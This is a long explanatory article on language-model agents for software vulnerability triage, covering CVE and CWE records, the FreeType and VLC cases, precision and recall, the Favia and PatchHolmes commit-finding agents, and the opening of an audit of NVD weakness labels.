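# Language-model agents for software vulnerability triage with CVE and CWE records, and how reliable they are

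## What vulnerability triage is and which records an agent reads

Vulnerability triage means deciding whether a reported security flaw in software is real, whether it affects a given product and how urgent it is. Companies' security teams, volunteers who maintain open-source projects and distributors who package those projects all do this work. They use bug reports, warnings from code scanners and two public catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes general types of flaw. Language-model agents now do part of this triage. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a database lookup or a file search, and reads the results until it gives a verdict.

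The volume of records explains much of the interest in automation. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November 2026. The website CVE.ICU's count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people using AI to search for flaws. By the company's figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so a team that treated every record alike would spend nearly all its time on flaws that no attacker is known to use.

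### How a flaw becomes a public record

Usually, someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The finder or the maintainer then requests a CVE number. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the CVE programme began in 1999, the MITRE Corporation maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security sponsors it. MITRE and the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers. CNAs include software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national incident-response teams.

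The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CNA with the best-fitting remit, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to issue a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another CNA to act. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE serves as the CNA of last resort and accepts requests directly from the discoverer when the supplier refuses or does not answer.

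A CNA can reserve a CVE number while the details are still secret. Once it discloses the number, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must contain at least one affected product, the type of vulnerability, a prose description and one public reference. A severity score is not required, and the fixed version is only recommended.

A published CVE number does not prove that the flaw is real. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number anyway, so that people have a common name for the issue while they discuss it. Suppliers and others can contest the record afterwards, and the CNA may then mark it "disputed" or withdraw it as "rejected".

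New records normally appear within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST staff may then add data, which they call enrichment. Under NIST's procedure, an analyst reads the references and searches the web for more, picks a CWE label from a shortened list, adds a severity score if the record lacks one, and writes a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions, which scanners can match against an inventory. A second analyst checks the result. NIST uses only public material and warns that its product lists may have gaps. Since April 2026, it has prioritized enriching the records with the greatest potential impact. The records an agent reads therefore vary widely in completeness, and many contain little beyond what the CNA wrote.

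### One record, field by field

CVE-2025-27363 is a vulnerability in FreeType, an open-source library that other programs use to draw text. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-27363* (2025), lists Facebook as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), although Facebook does not maintain FreeType. Facebook reserved the number on 21 February 2025 and published the record on 11 March.

The description places the flaw in a few lines of code that handle a particular kind of font. The code assigns a signed short, a small whole number that can be negative, to an unsigned long, a type that cannot hold negative values. A negative number therefore becomes a very large positive one. The code then adds a fixed value, and the sum exceeds the largest number the type can hold and starts again near zero. FreeType reserves a block of memory of that size, which is much too small, and writes up to six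 long integers outside it. An attacker who supplies the font may be able to use this to run their own code, and according to the description, someone may already have done so.

The severity score is 8.1 out of 10, or "high", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A person answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula calculates the score from the answers. BellSoft's *CVE-2025-27363*, a software vendor's page on the flaw, lists the answers: the attack works over a network, is of high complexity, needs no privileges and no action by the user, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Changing only the complexity to low would raise the score to 9.8, which counts as "critical". Facebook's own scoring string lists complexity as high in the part that produces the 8.1, but as low in an optional part for particular environments.

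For affected versions, the record has a single range, every FreeType release up to and including 2.13.0. The weakness label is CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write.

Facebook supplied one reference, to its own advisory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds data to CVE records, supplied links to an Android security bulletin and to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The CVE Program added fourteen more links, thirteen to mailing-list posts and one to a Debian notice. None of them leads directly to the fixing commit, the change in FreeType's repository that removes the flaw, so a reader has to find it inside one of the posts.

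CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 6 May 2025, and NIST's *CVE-2025-27363 Detail*, the NVD's version of the record, gives 27 May as the due date for action. CISA's assessment of 7 May lists exploitation as "active", technical impact as "total", and automation of the attack as "no". Its entry for 11 March had listed exploitation as "none", according to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-27363* (2025). Two agents with the same instructions, one run on the day of publication and one two months later, would have read conflicting information about whether attackers were using the flaw.

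### The weakness entry behind the label

A CVE record describes one flaw in one piece of code and points to a CWE entry, which describes the general mistake. MITRE's *CWE-787*, for example, covers programs that write data past the end, or before the beginning, of the block of memory intended for it. The consequences can range from a crash to the execution of an attacker's code, and the entry lists the weakness as common in C and C++.

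MITRE arranges the entries in levels. A Pillar is the most general, and below it a Class describes a weakness very abstractly, usually without reference to any language or technology. A Base entry is specific enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the weakness. A Variant is narrower still and usually belongs to a particular language or technology. Around CWE-787 the tree looks like this, with some of its children left out:

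- Class CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer
  - Base CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write
    - Variant CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow
    - Variant CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow

The FreeType description mentions a buffer in the heap, the region of memory from which a program requests blocks while it runs. CWE-122 therefore seems a closer fit than the label on the record. In advice reproduced in GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write*, MITRE allows labellers to use CWE-787 but urges them to look at its more specific children and at the errors that led to the bad write.

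Those earlier errors have CWE numbers too. MITRE's first example under CWE-787 is a font library whose flaw matches the FreeType description step for step. A faulty conversion from signed to unsigned (CWE-195) leads to a wraparound (CWE-190), then to a buffer of the wrong size (CWE-131), and finally to the out-of-bounds write. A labeller who wants the root cause could reasonably choose a number from earlier in that chain. Such choices partly explain why Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, found that only about half of the NVD labels they audited exactly matched the one their tool derived from the code.

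### The separate questions of triage

Triage involves at least five decisions: whether the report is true, what type of weakness it concerns, whether it affects a particular product, which change fixes it, and how urgent it is. Getting one right does not settle the others, and the FreeType flaw made nearly all of them difficult.

The flaw was real, but which versions it affected was disputed before publication. The FreeType developer Alexei Podtelezhnikov (2025), in *Re: CVE-2025-27363*, wrote that the first claim had covered versions up to 2.13.2, and that the project had pushed that boundary back by a year and a half. Podtelezhnikov suspected that Meta had used AI tools to scan FreeType's history for changes in how the code handles memory. This is a guess, but it would explain why the report was right about the bug and wrong about the versions. The strongest evidence that a report is true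 is a reproducer, a test or input that makes the fault happen again. Three days after publication, Marc Deslauriers (2025) of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, was still asking in the same discussion whether one existed.

The type of weakness matters because investigators use it to decide what to look for. Someone who knows the flaw is an out-of-bounds write will check where the program reserves memory and how it computes the size. The same person or agent would check different code if the flaw were labeled "information exposure".

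Comparing version numbers is often enough to tell whether the flaw affects a given product. The affected range is "up to 2.13.0", so Hyland, whose document-processing product contains FreeType 2.13.3, could mark it "Not Affected" in Hyland's *CVE-2025-27363* (2025). This comparison is unreliable for Linux distributions, because they copy security fixes into old versions without changing the main version number. Debian's *CVE-2025-27363*, the tracker page for the flaw, lists Debian 12's FreeType as "fixed" although its version is 2.12.1. A scanner that compares only the main version numbers would wrongly report it as vulnerable, which is a false positive. For Debian 11, the page lists two builds of version 2.10.4, one vulnerable and one fixed, whose full version strings differ only in the last character.

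The question gets harder when the flawed code sits inside another program. Under the CNA rules, products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE number, so the record for a library covers an unknown number of products that it does not list. In a note on the FreeType flaw, which the vulnerability database GCVE reprints, CISA tells readers to check with each vendor. In April 2026 an academic researcher who signs as vulgraph (2026) did this for FontForge, a font editor, and reported in *CVE-2025-27363* that it inherits the flaw when it runs with an old FreeType. FontForge's maintainers closed the report within hours. Their guidelines reject security reports without a fix, and they also hold that FontForge should never receive untrusted input. In a reply, the Gentoo Linux developer Sam James (2026) did not find that position unreasonable, but wondered whether everyone who uses FontForge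 or writes scripts that call it is aware of it. Both sides could agree on which code is present and still disagree on whether FontForge has a vulnerability.

Finding the commit that fixes a vulnerability is a separate search problem. Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) point out in *Favia* that the Linux kernel's repository holds more than 1.4 million commits, few of which concern security, and that anyone who maintains a modified copy of a program needs the exact change to carry it over. For FreeType, Debian lists three commits: a prerequisite, the fix itself (included in version 2.13.1) and a follow-up (in 2.13.3). Michel Lind wrote in the public notice that the main commit "fixes most of the issue", as quoted in a reply by Jonathan Wright (2025) of the AlmaLinux project. When distributors adapted the fix to older versions, Deslauriers found that one adaptation seemed to be missing parts.

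A year later, in a message about FontForge, vulgraph named a different commit as the fix and listed versions up to 2.13.2 as vulnerable, the same boundary that FreeType's developers had rejected. The official record now links to posts on that mailing list from 16 and 19 April 2026, the dates of vulgraph's message and James's reply, so anyone who follows all the references will find both the official range and its contradiction.

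Urgency depends least on the text of the record. The urgency of the FreeType flaw changed between March and May because the evidence that attackers were using it changed, which did not require a change to its score of 8.1. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues for setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected system is, and what its failure would cost the business. Of these, only evidence of exploitation can come from a public database. For example, a web service that accepts fonts from strangers needs the fix much sooner than a designer's computer that opens its owner's fonts, though both may run the same FreeType build.

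### How an agent works through a record

The program that runs the model gives it a task, such as deciding whether a server is vulnerable to CVE-2025-27363, and a list of tools with a short description of each. The model does not access the database or files directly. It writes a request, such as one for the CVE record, and the program carries out the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes its next request. It might ask to search the repository for a function name, then to open one of the matching files. This continues until the model writes a verdict or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

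Favia, a system by Storhaug and colleagues, follows this pattern. Its agent works in a copy of the repository from before a candidate change. It retrieves the CVE and CWE reports, locates the affected component, navigates the code, and judges whether the change removes the cause of the flaw. Unlike a model given only the record and the change, the agent can look up other information it needs.

Reading more sources can correct an agent's answer or make it worse. Suppose a server runs Debian 12. The agent fetches the record, reads that versions up to 2.13.0 are affected, searches the list of installed packages and finds FreeType 2.12.1. If it stops there, it reports a vulnerability that Debian has already fixed. Checking Debian's tracker would correct the error. But an agent checking a server with FreeType 2.13.1 would get the right answer from the record alone, and could switch to a wrong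 one after following the references as far as the April 2026 message. It would have to weigh conflicting sources, as a human analyst would, with no marker in the record to show which link to trust.

### Precision, recall and what arrives

Precision and recall measure how well a person or an agent sorts reports. Precision is the share of the reports judged real that are real, and recall is the share of the real reports that are found. A filter that passes every report has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that passes only the most obvious report may have perfect precision but miss nearly all the other real ones.

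A hypothetical filter for incoming security reports keeps 95% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. The table shows its average results on two batches of 100 reports.

| | 5 of 100 reports are true | 16 of 100 reports are true |
|---|---|---|
| True reports passed | 4.75 | 15.2 |
| True reports lost | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| False reports passed | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 33% | 64% |

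The filter is the same in every column. If *p* is the share of true reports among incoming reports, the filter's precision is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)), which exceeds one half only when *p* is above roughly 9.5%. When true reports are scarce, even a small error rate on the many false ones lets through more false reports than there are true ones.

The formula also shows that, in the batch with 5 true reports, rejecting more false reports can improve precision much more than catching more true ones. A filter that caught all the true reports instead of 95% would raise precision only from 33% to 34%, while one that rejected 99% of the false reports instead of 90% would raise it to 83%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reflect this difference. The original filter is right about 90% of the time on that batch, but a filter that rejected every report would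 be right 95% of the time and find none of the true ones.

A filter with a precision of 33% can still be useful. The maintainer reads about 14 reports instead of 100 and misses one true report in twenty. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected reports, because rejecting a true report may leave a flaw open, while passing a false one wastes an hour or an afternoon of the maintainer's time. Precision also depends on the share of incoming reports that are true. If the same 5 true reports arrived among 1,000 instead of 100, the unchanged filter would pass about 104 reports, and fewer than 5% of them would be true.

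## Favia: an agent that matches a CVE record to the change that fixed it

Favia, which Storhaug and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for the commit that fixed a vulnerability when the CVE record does not link to it. With the best of the three models they tried, its agent recognised 98% of the fixes it examined, but only a little over half of all fixes reached the agent.

### Why the fixing commit matters and is hard to find

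The fixing commit lets people repair modified copies of a program, and it can also supply information that the record lacks. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (Paixão, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2015-1421, a Linux kernel flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. The vulnerable code exists only in kernels built with support for SCTP, a network protocol that the default configurations leave out. The record's description does not mention this requirement, but the paper's tool could derive it from the fix.

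Most CVE records have no link to a fix. Paixão and colleagues found that about 25% of the 299,940 records in the NVD up to July 2025 referred to a patch of any kind, and only 12,392 (4%) referred to a commit on GitHub. Some of the missing links are for commercial products whose code is not public, but many open-source records lack them too. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) of IBM Research collected 5,902 high-severity records for open-source projects, and 2,439 (41%) of them contained a direct link to a commit.

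Searching the repository for the CVE number seldom helps. *PatchFinder* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that only 12% of commits mention the corresponding number. The record and the commit message also often describe the flaw differently. *PatchHolmes* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a record typically names the symptom, such as a buffer overflow, while the developer's message names the underlying error, such as an out-of-bounds read. Some messages contain almost no information. *CommitShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a fix described only as "fixed #2563".

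The changed code alone is weak evidence that a commit is a security fix. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose (2026) trained 270 models to recognise security fixes. When set to wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary commits, every fine-tuned model given only code missed at least 80% of the fixes. Even a 0.5% rate would produce about 7,000 false alarms in a repository the size of the Linux kernel's.

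The hardest commits to rule out are those that resemble the fix. Storhaug and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2014-100019, a flaw in the database library POMM that let attackers insert their own database commands. The fix makes `PgLTree.php` handle quotation marks and backslashes safely. Another commit in the same repository changes how `PgEntity.php` handles backslashes, but does not affect the flaw. To tell the two apart, a person would search the code for everything that uses `PgLTree` and check whether the second change affects any of it. Favia's agent has the tools to do the same.

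### How Favia works

Running a large language model on every commit in a big repository would cost too much, so Favia first ranks the commits with a cheaper program, PatchFinder. PatchFinder compares the CVE description with each commit's message and changed lines. It counts the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and uses CodeReviewer, a small language model for code changes, to estimate how close they are in meaning. It keeps the 100 commits with the highest combined scores. A second copy of CodeReviewer, trained further on known pairs of CVE records and fixes, then reranks these, and Favia keeps the top ten.

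An agent then judges each of the ten in a separate run. It starts with the CVE number, the lines that the commit changed, and a copy of the repository from just before the commit. It does not start with the CVE description, which it has to look up. The agent writes short pieces of Python that call its tools:

- The CVE report returns the description, severity scores, weakness labels, affected versions and any known exploitation.
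- The CWE report returns the general description of a weakness, its usual consequences and related entries.
- Code search finds a piece of text anywhere in the repository, and file search finds files by name.
- Two viewing tools open a file and scroll through it, 100 lines at a time.

The agent is instructed not to treat a change in the right file, or even a CVE number in the commit message, as proof that the code fixes the flaw. It must answer within 20 steps, giving an explanation, a confidence from 1 to 5, and a verdict of true or false.

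In most runs, the agent opens the CVE report first, then looks for the files the report mentions, and then alternates between opening files and scrolling through them. It therefore relies on the report to interpret the flaw, and a wrong CWE label could lead it to look for the wrong kind of fix.

### The VLC example

CVE-2014-9625 is a flaw in the VLC media player's updater. According to NVD's *CVE-2014-9625* (2020), the function `GetUpdateFile` wrongly converts a 64-bit integer to a 32-bit one. This cuts off large numbers, so VLC can reserve too little memory for the file it downloads and then write past the end of that memory.

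The correct fix is public. In a January 2015 mailing-list message, *Vulnerabilities in VLC 2.1.5*, Yamaguchi (2015) quotes the CVE number's assignment next to a link to commit fbe2837. A month later, the developers announced in VideoLAN's *Security Advisory 1501* (2015) that VLC 2.1.6 fixed the problem.

PatchFinder's list of ten candidates for this record included an unrelated commit, 705a427, in sixth place. That commit changes a function that encodes text for XML files. The function opens a stream in memory, and the commit adds a check that this has succeeded. Storhaug and colleagues compared how three systems judged it:

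- CommitShield accepted it as a vulnerability fix, because the missing check could have led to undefined behaviour.
- LLM4VFD, the system from *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025), also accepted it. It compared the commit with an old security fix in Kodi, another media player, while conceding that the change did not address a buffer overflow.
- Favia rejected it, because the file, the function and the type of flaw all differed from those in the record.

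Favia's agent also looked up `GetUpdateFile` in the older copy of the repository and found the flaw already fixed there. This alone is strong evidence that the commit is not the fix, since an earlier commit had already repaired the flaw.

The comparison is not quite fair to CommitShield, whose task is broader than Favia's. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues describe it, their program takes a commit and determines whether it fixes any vulnerability. They designed it to catch fixes before the flaw becomes public, when there may be no CVE record to compare with. Its answer here is still open to objection, because the new check is ordinary error handling. LLM4VFD's explanation does not mention the updater or the integer conversion either. Some of Favia's advantage probably comes from comparing the commit with the record, which a much cheaper program could also do.

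Here again, identifying the correct commit did not settle whether a product was affected. Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-9625* (2020) names the correct commit but lists Ubuntu's VLC packages as "not affected" because they do not enable VLC's own updater.

### Test data and scores

For their test, Storhaug and colleagues started from a collection of 17,293 CVE records with known fixes. They downloaded 3,708 repositories from GitHub and kept the fixes plus up to 5,000 other commits from each. Removing unusually long changes left 8,283,424 commits. They set aside a tenth of the fixes for testing and used no repository for both training and testing.

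The researchers ran Favia, LLM4VFD and CommitShield with three downloadable models: Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion). In one setting, the wrong candidates for each CVE record were random commits from the same repository. In the setting they call realistic, the candidates were PatchFinder's top ten, so the wrong ones resembled the fix.

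The table gives the results. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

| Model | System | F1, random candidates | Precision, similar candidates | Recall, similar candidates | F1, similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Favia | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| | LLM4VFD | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| | CommitShield | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
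| Llama 3.3 | Favia | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| | LLM4VFD | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| | CommitShield | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 | Favia | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| | LLM4VFD | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| | CommitShield | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Favia has the highest F1 with every model, but its lead varies. With Llama on the similar candidates, it beats LLM4VFD by only 0.01. Storhaug and colleagues report that Favia improves precision over earlier systems based on language models by up to 92%. That figure matches the rise in precision with Gemma from 0.12 for CommitShield, the weaker of the two rivals, to 0.23 for Favia. PatchFinder was also tested as a classifier on its own, without an agent, and its F1 of 0.38 on the similar candidates was slightly higher than Favia's with Gemma.

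All three systems did much worse on similar candidates than on random ones. With Qwen, Favia's precision fell from 0.82 to 0.39. Part of that drop came from the random set's larger share of true fixes rather than from similarity. Yang and colleagues, who later reused the set of similar candidates, count 1,252 records with ten candidates each. About 8.6% of those candidates were true fixes. If the random set was about as large, nearly 15% of its candidates were true fixes.

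These numbers imply that the agent accepted roughly 3.5% of random wrong commits and 14.5% of similar ones. If only 8.6% of the random set had been true fixes, precision would have been about 0.71. The lower share of true fixes therefore explains roughly a quarter of the fall in precision, and the greater difficulty of the candidates explains the rest. Tests with random commits, which were common in earlier work, thus make such systems look considerably better than they would be in use.

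### From the ten candidates to all fixes

The recall of 0.98 covers only fixes that PatchFinder had placed among its ten candidates. If the fix was not there, the agent had no chance to find it, and the score does not count this as a miss. Storhaug and colleagues report that 1,081 of the 1,857 true fixes in the test data reached the agent. The recall of the whole system with Qwen is therefore

0.98 × 1,081 / 1,857 ≈ 0.57.

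The true figure may be lower, at 47%, because they state elsewhere in the paper that PatchFinder's ten candidates contain at most 48% of the fixes. They do not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues counted records instead of fixes and found a correct commit among the ten candidates for 577 of the 1,252 records, or 46%.

PatchFinder had done much better when Li and colleagues, who built it, tested it on 4,789 CVE records from 532 projects. They reported that it put the fix in the top ten 80.63% of the time. Storhaug and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the choice of test data matters. PatchFinder's lower score in the Favia test also means that the ranking stage loses far more fixes than the agent does, so improving only the agent could add very little.

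The fixes that survive PatchFinder's ranking should be easier to connect to the record than the ones it drops, because it selects commits that resemble the description. Storhaug and colleagues argue that they are harder, because similar commits surround them. But with Qwen, the agent's recall was higher on the set PatchFinder selected (0.98) than on the random one (0.92). Storhaug and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring. They say the random set sometimes includes commits that fix a different vulnerability, and rejecting them lowers Favia's score.

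With Qwen, 1,059 correct acceptances at a precision of 0.39 imply that Favia accepted about 2,700 commits, or more than two per CVE record on average. Someone would still have to choose between the accepted commits, and for about half of the records none of them would be right. This conflicts with the claim by Storhaug and colleagues that Favia can fully automate the choice of the correct patch.

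A ranked list that a person checks can already be useful. Li and colleagues used PatchFinder to find 533 missing fixes, which they submitted to the CVE programme. CVE Numbering Authorities confirmed 482 of them.

### Why the agent accepts wrong commits

Nearly all of Favia's errors are false acceptances. When it uses Qwen to judge the similar candidates, the scores imply about 1,650 false acceptances and about 20 missed fixes.

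Storhaug and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sort the records of the failed runs into eight categories by cause of failure. On the similar candidates, it put 58.7% under "superficial association", meaning the agent had accepted a commit because of shared keywords, file names or a general resemblance, without showing that the change removed the flaw. It put another 29.8% under misinterpretation of the CVE record, meaning the agent had misunderstood the cause of the flaw, the affected component or how an attack works. On the random candidates, the shares were 55.9% and 22.9%.

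Short descriptions make both kinds of error more likely. For example, CVE-2021-4118 is described only as "Deserialization of Untrusted Data" in the machine-learning library pytorch-lightning. That is enough to reject a random commit that fixes a typo in the documentation, but it helps little in choosing among several commits that all change how the library loads data.

The percentages are less certain than they look because the sorting model was given the agent's task, written reasoning and tool calls, but not the tools' output. Its input showed that the agent had opened a file, for instance, but not whether the file supported the agent's conclusion. A run in which the agent misread good evidence may therefore look the same as one in which it never found any. Storhaug and colleagues may be right to conclude that the agent fails because it reasons badly about what it finds, rather than because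 it searches too little, but this method is poorly suited to telling the two apart.

### Answers from memory

The CVE records in the test are public, and many link to their fixes. A model may have seen both in training and could then give the right answer without investigating. It would do worse on new vulnerabilities, which are the ones people need help with.

Favia's design offers a partial check, because the agent sees the CVE description only if it fetches it with a tool. If it answers without doing so, it has only the CVE number, the changed code and whatever the model memorized in training. On the similar candidates, Llama answered without fetching the description in 2,958 runs, or 24% of those that Storhaug and colleagues count as successful. Gemma did so in 0.8% and Qwen in none.

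Storhaug and colleagues read some of these runs and often found that the commit changed only documentation or was plainly irrelevant, so the agent could dismiss it without knowing what the vulnerability was. The 24% therefore probably overestimates how often Llama relied on memory.

For Qwen, however, a rate of zero does not rule out memory, since a model can open the record and still recognise the answer. The test records come from a collection published in April 2024, and all three models were released later. Storhaug and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude the possibility that the models remembered answers from training. A test on vulnerabilities disclosed after the models were trained would be much more convincing.

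### What it costs

Favia used an average of about 67,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per run, compared with about 10,000 for CommitShield and 7,500 for LLM4VFD. Almost all of Favia's tokens were input, because the model receives the whole history of the run again at every step.

Storhaug and colleagues convert this into money at the February 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model they did not test with Favia. One run would cost about $0.13. They write that the total per vulnerability stays "well below one dollar", but then calculate $1.30 for ten candidates, which is the figure that follows from their own numbers. With the model they did use, ten runs would cost about five cents at the rate that Yang and colleagues paid for Qwen.

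The Favia paper also estimates the cost of the extra accuracy. Averaged over the three models, Favia found 42 more fixes than LLM4VFD, and the paper multiplies this by $1.30, the cost of running Favia on one record, to get $54.60. But a user can't know in advance which 42 records will benefit, so they would have to run Favia on all of them. For 1,252 records at GPT-5.2 prices, Favia would cost about $1,630 and LLM4VFD $250. The difference of about $1,380 is roughly $33 for each additional fix, which may still be cheap compared with an analyst's time if the vulnerability is serious.

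### Comparing candidates with each other

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues compared Favia with their own system, PatchHolmes, on 809 CVE records from another collection, using the same Qwen model for both. PatchHolmes chose the correct commit for 59.95% of the records. Favia's first choice was correct for 34.61%, and this rose to 39.80% when it received its candidates from PatchHolmes's ranking stage.

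The main difference from PatchHolmes is that Favia judges each candidate separately. For CVE-2015-9251, a flaw in the JavaScript library jQuery, Favia accepted all ten candidates with the maximum confidence of 5, so their original order decided the ranking, and the top candidate was wrong. The PatchHolmes agent starts with a list of 100 candidates, one line each. It usually opens between three and ten of them, then submits a single answer. For the jQuery record, it read five commits and picked the correct one, which was ninth in the list.

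Yang and colleagues then removed parts of PatchHolmes to see what each contributed. Without an agent, taking the top-ranked commit was right for 32.63% of the records. An agent that could see only the one-line list reached 48.21%. Letting it open an overview of each commit raised this to 57.48%, and showing it the changed code added the last two and a half points. The agent has no tool for searching the rest of the repository, which the Favia paper describes as the most important part of Favia. PatchHolmes did well without such a tool, but Yang and colleagues did not test adding one, so it might still help.

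Giving the agent the complete NVD report, with severity scores and weakness labels, did not improve its results. It was right for 59.83% of the records with the full report and 59.95% with only the short description.

The comparison warrants some caution because Yang and colleagues designed PatchHolmes to pick one commit and scored both systems on that task. Favia gives a separate verdict on each commit, so they had to build a ranking from its confidence scores. Favia's low result may partly reflect how poorly those scores separate the candidates, which is a different weakness from failing to recognise the fix. PatchHolmes also did well on Favia's own candidate lists, choosing a correct commit for 39.86% of the 1,252 records, where the most any system could achieve was 46.10%.

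Neither team tested the strongest commercial models. Among the models Yang and colleagues tried, the choice of model mattered less than how the candidates were presented to the agent. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 59.09%, less than a percentage point below the one with 235 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 56.98% and 49.81%. Stronger models might misread fewer records, but they could not recover a fix that the ranking stage had dropped. That stage dropped the fix for about 12% of the records in PatchHolmes and more than half in Favia.

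Some of the answers these tests treat as correct are wrong. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities with several patches, found records that list commits unrelated to the fix. For example, the record for CVE-2018-8729 lists one real fix and one commit that only updates the project's README. An agent that rejected the README commit would be right, but a test based on the record would count a miss. Other records omit earlier changes that the fix needs to work, so one correct commit may not be enough to repair an old version. A newer system, HARPOON, is designed to recover the whole set of commits. According to *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026), it uses OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano model to identify commits that fix the flaw, then uses them as starting points for reconstructing the rest.

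All of these tests are also biased, because they can include only vulnerabilities whose fix someone has already found. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 63% of the records in the major databases have no patch link, and those are likely to include the harder cases. The work at IBM gives some idea of how an agent does on them. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues had their agent search the repositories' histories for the 3,958 remaining records where no link had led to a verified fix, and it recovered 766 fixes, or about 19%. For the others, it found either no commit it could confidently connect to the vulnerability or too many plausible ones to check.

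## An audit of the weakness labels in the National Vulnerability Database

Favia's agent usually reads a record's weakness label before it looks at any code, and it can't determine from the record whether the label is right. In August 2026, Nong and colleagues published an audit of the NVD's labels on 15,556 CVE records for open-source software from 2017 to 2026. About half of the labels exactly matched the one that their tool, CWEAgent, derived from the evidence. The evidence contradicted only 3.63% of all labels, and most of the other mismatches involved labels that were too broad or debatable.

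### A label that names the consequence

CVE-2026-26014 is a flaw in Pion DTLS, a library that encrypts network traffic. The library uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that needs a new number, called a nonce, for every message sent under the same key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker may be able to recover the key that protects messages against forgery. The affected versions chose 64 bits of each nonce at random, so two messages could receive the same nonce. For *n* messages, the chance of a repeat is roughly *n*² / 2⁶⁵, or one in a million after about six million messages. The fix fills those bits with the message's sequence number, according to the advisory reprinted in GCVE's *GHSA-9F3F-WV7R-QC8R* (2026).

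The mistake has its own entry in the catalogue, MITRE's *CWE-323* (Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption). It is a Base entry, and MITRE allows its use as a label. But the label in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026), is CWE-200 (Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor), which describes what an attacker gains. MITRE's *CWE-200* advises against using that entry as a label because dozens of different weaknesses can lead to a loss of confidentiality. The general rule, in MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, is to label the underlying mistake and to choose a Base or Variant entry whenever possible.

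Nong and colleagues call CWE-200 the NVD's label because the NVD displays it, but GitHub chose it as the CNA for this record. The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26014* (2026) shows three different labels. GitHub's CWE-200 came first, on 11 February. CWE-323 followed on 12 February and also appears in Red Hat's own record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-26014* (2026). On 13 February, NIST added "NVD-CWE-noinfo", which its analysts use when they have too little information to choose a label, although the description mentions "the reuse of a nonce". An agent's answer could therefore depend on whose copy of the record it opened.

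Other websites use these labels. The vulnerability site CVEFeed, in *CVE-2026-26014* (2026), lists 59 attack patterns for this flaw, apparently because its software looked up the ones associated with CWE-200. They include shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen from behind them. The page still shows a severity score of 9.1 at the top, although NIST replaced it with 5.9 within two weeks.

### How the audit works

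Many earlier programs for assigning CWE labels learned from records that the NVD had already labelled. A program trained that way would be a poor auditor. It might learn to answer CWE-200 whenever a description mentions exposed data, and would then count the same habit in the NVD as correct. Nong and colleagues avoided this circularity by building CWEAgent on MITRE's definitions, without training it on NVD labels. It works in four steps:

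1. A language model rewrites each of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows as labels into a fixed form, which Nong and colleagues call a "seclometry". The form has eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security rule it breaks, its effects, and similar weaknesses that people might confuse with it. The model also sorts the entries into groups of similar ones, separately for each field.
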